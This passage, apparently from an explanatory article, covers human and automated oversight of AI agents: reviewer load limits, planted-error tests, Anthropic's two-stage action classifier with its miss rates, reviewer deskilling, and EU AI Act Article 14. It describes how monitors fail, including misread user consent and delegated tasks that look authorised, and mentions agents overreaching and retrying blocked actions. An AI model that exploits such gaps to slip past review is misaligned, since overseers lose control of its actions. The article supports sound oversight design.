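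People may also disagree about what is risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model judged the 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer, but only 45 as a "cautious" one. Many of the cases were deliberately difficult, and the scoring software could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. Sorting should work better on ordinary purchases, but the company has to decide what it considers risky before software can apply the rule.

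With plan approval, the manager could agree to up to 1,100 motors for the month at no more than $42 each, and ordinary code would escalate only orders outside those limits. This would stop the order for 11,800 motors, provided she approved the plan before the forecast went wrong. If the plan came from the bad forecast, one careless approval would authorise everything in it. Something also has to make the agent follow the plan, because people may assume that it will. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

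A limit on each reviewer's load would deal with the second link directly. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum for each level of risk and tracking how long items have been waiting. When the load passes the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. It must not approve the overflow automatically, because a cascade would then get past review just by being large. The limit causes delays, and the company may be tempted to raise it whenever work piles up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but evidence is mixed on whether breaks help people who handle one case after another.

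The planted-error test described earlier can also show where to set the limit, and Reid and colleagues would add replays of near misses. For past cases with no obvious right answer, reviewers with plenty of time would first establish one, and the company would then compare it with what people decide under normal load. To test the loop's second link, the company should plant similar errors on randomly chosen quiet and busy days.

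A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often the manager misses them. If she gets one each working day and misses 4 of 20 in a month, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Combining several months or reviewers would narrow that range. Planted errors also add to her workload, and the software must prevent any she approves from becoming real orders. If the company uses the results to judge her performance, she may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

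### Letting a classifier decide first

A classifier could make most of the decisions before a person sees them. In March 2026 Anthropic published test results for the classifier in Claude Code's Auto mode. It skips file reads and edits to files inside the project, and checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, in two stages. A quick filter that tends to block runs first, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the action before deciding.

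| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 artificial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

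In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the change's history.

A classifier could weaken the second link, because a long queue shouldn't make it less accurate. It could also make the remaining review easier. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, these rates imply that the classifier blocks about eight harmful actions and four harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 12, two-thirds of the actions she saw would be harmful, instead of one in a hundred, and people are better at spotting things that aren't rare. But she would never see the two harmful actions the classifier missed, and it would probably miss similar ones again.

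When Anthropic's software blocks an agent's action, it returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. It stops the agent and prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present. An agent that keeps trying forbidden actions therefore interrupts the user once rather than at every refusal.

The classifier also runs when an agent delegates work and when the result comes back. The first check is needed because a sub-agent's classifier treats the orchestrator's instruction as if the user had written it, so an unauthorised task would look authorised. The second check covers the sub-agent's whole history, but it only attaches a warning to the result, so the orchestrator could still act on a bad result.

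People in Anthropic's study missed 86.4% of planted commands, about five times the classifier's miss rate, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different actions. Anthropic says the classifier is a clear improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks. It may be worse for those who examine every action carefully, and Anthropic doesn't consider it a replacement for careful human review where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

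### Keeping reviewers in practice

If software handles the routine requests, the people who review the rest may lose the skill to judge them. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing, yet they have to take over in the rare situations that need the most skill.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." The evidence is suggestive, but much of it comes from other kinds of work. It includes early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, research on how people lose skills after long use of automation, and developers' accounts of knowing their code less well. None of this shows how well people review agents after months of seeing fewer requests.

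Reviewers may adapt to agents, as some people expect, but probably more slowly than people learned how far to trust search engines. According to the paper, a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a reviewer to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way.

Sending the manager more requests wouldn't solve the problem, because clicking through sixty approvals doesn't give her practice at working out orders. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular work without AI help. The manager could calculate three of her sixty orders each day before seeing the agents' figures, which would take half an hour at ten minutes each. This would also check the agents' figures, since she would notice at once if she had calculated 1,000 motors and the agents requested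 11,800.

These should be current orders. Old cases would let her practise calculating, but she wouldn't learn from them that a supplier has become slower or that sales have dropped this month.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how it is used.

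These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Buying motors isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the pump company's purchasing agents, though it could cover an agent that screened the company's job applicants.

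The article sets no maximum number of requests per reviewer and no maximum miss rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises governance rules for listing what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether they realistically can. A company could give a reviewer a stop button and full training, then assign them 500 requests a day. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight, and they could judge this better from how many planted errors the reviewer catches than from the presence of the button.
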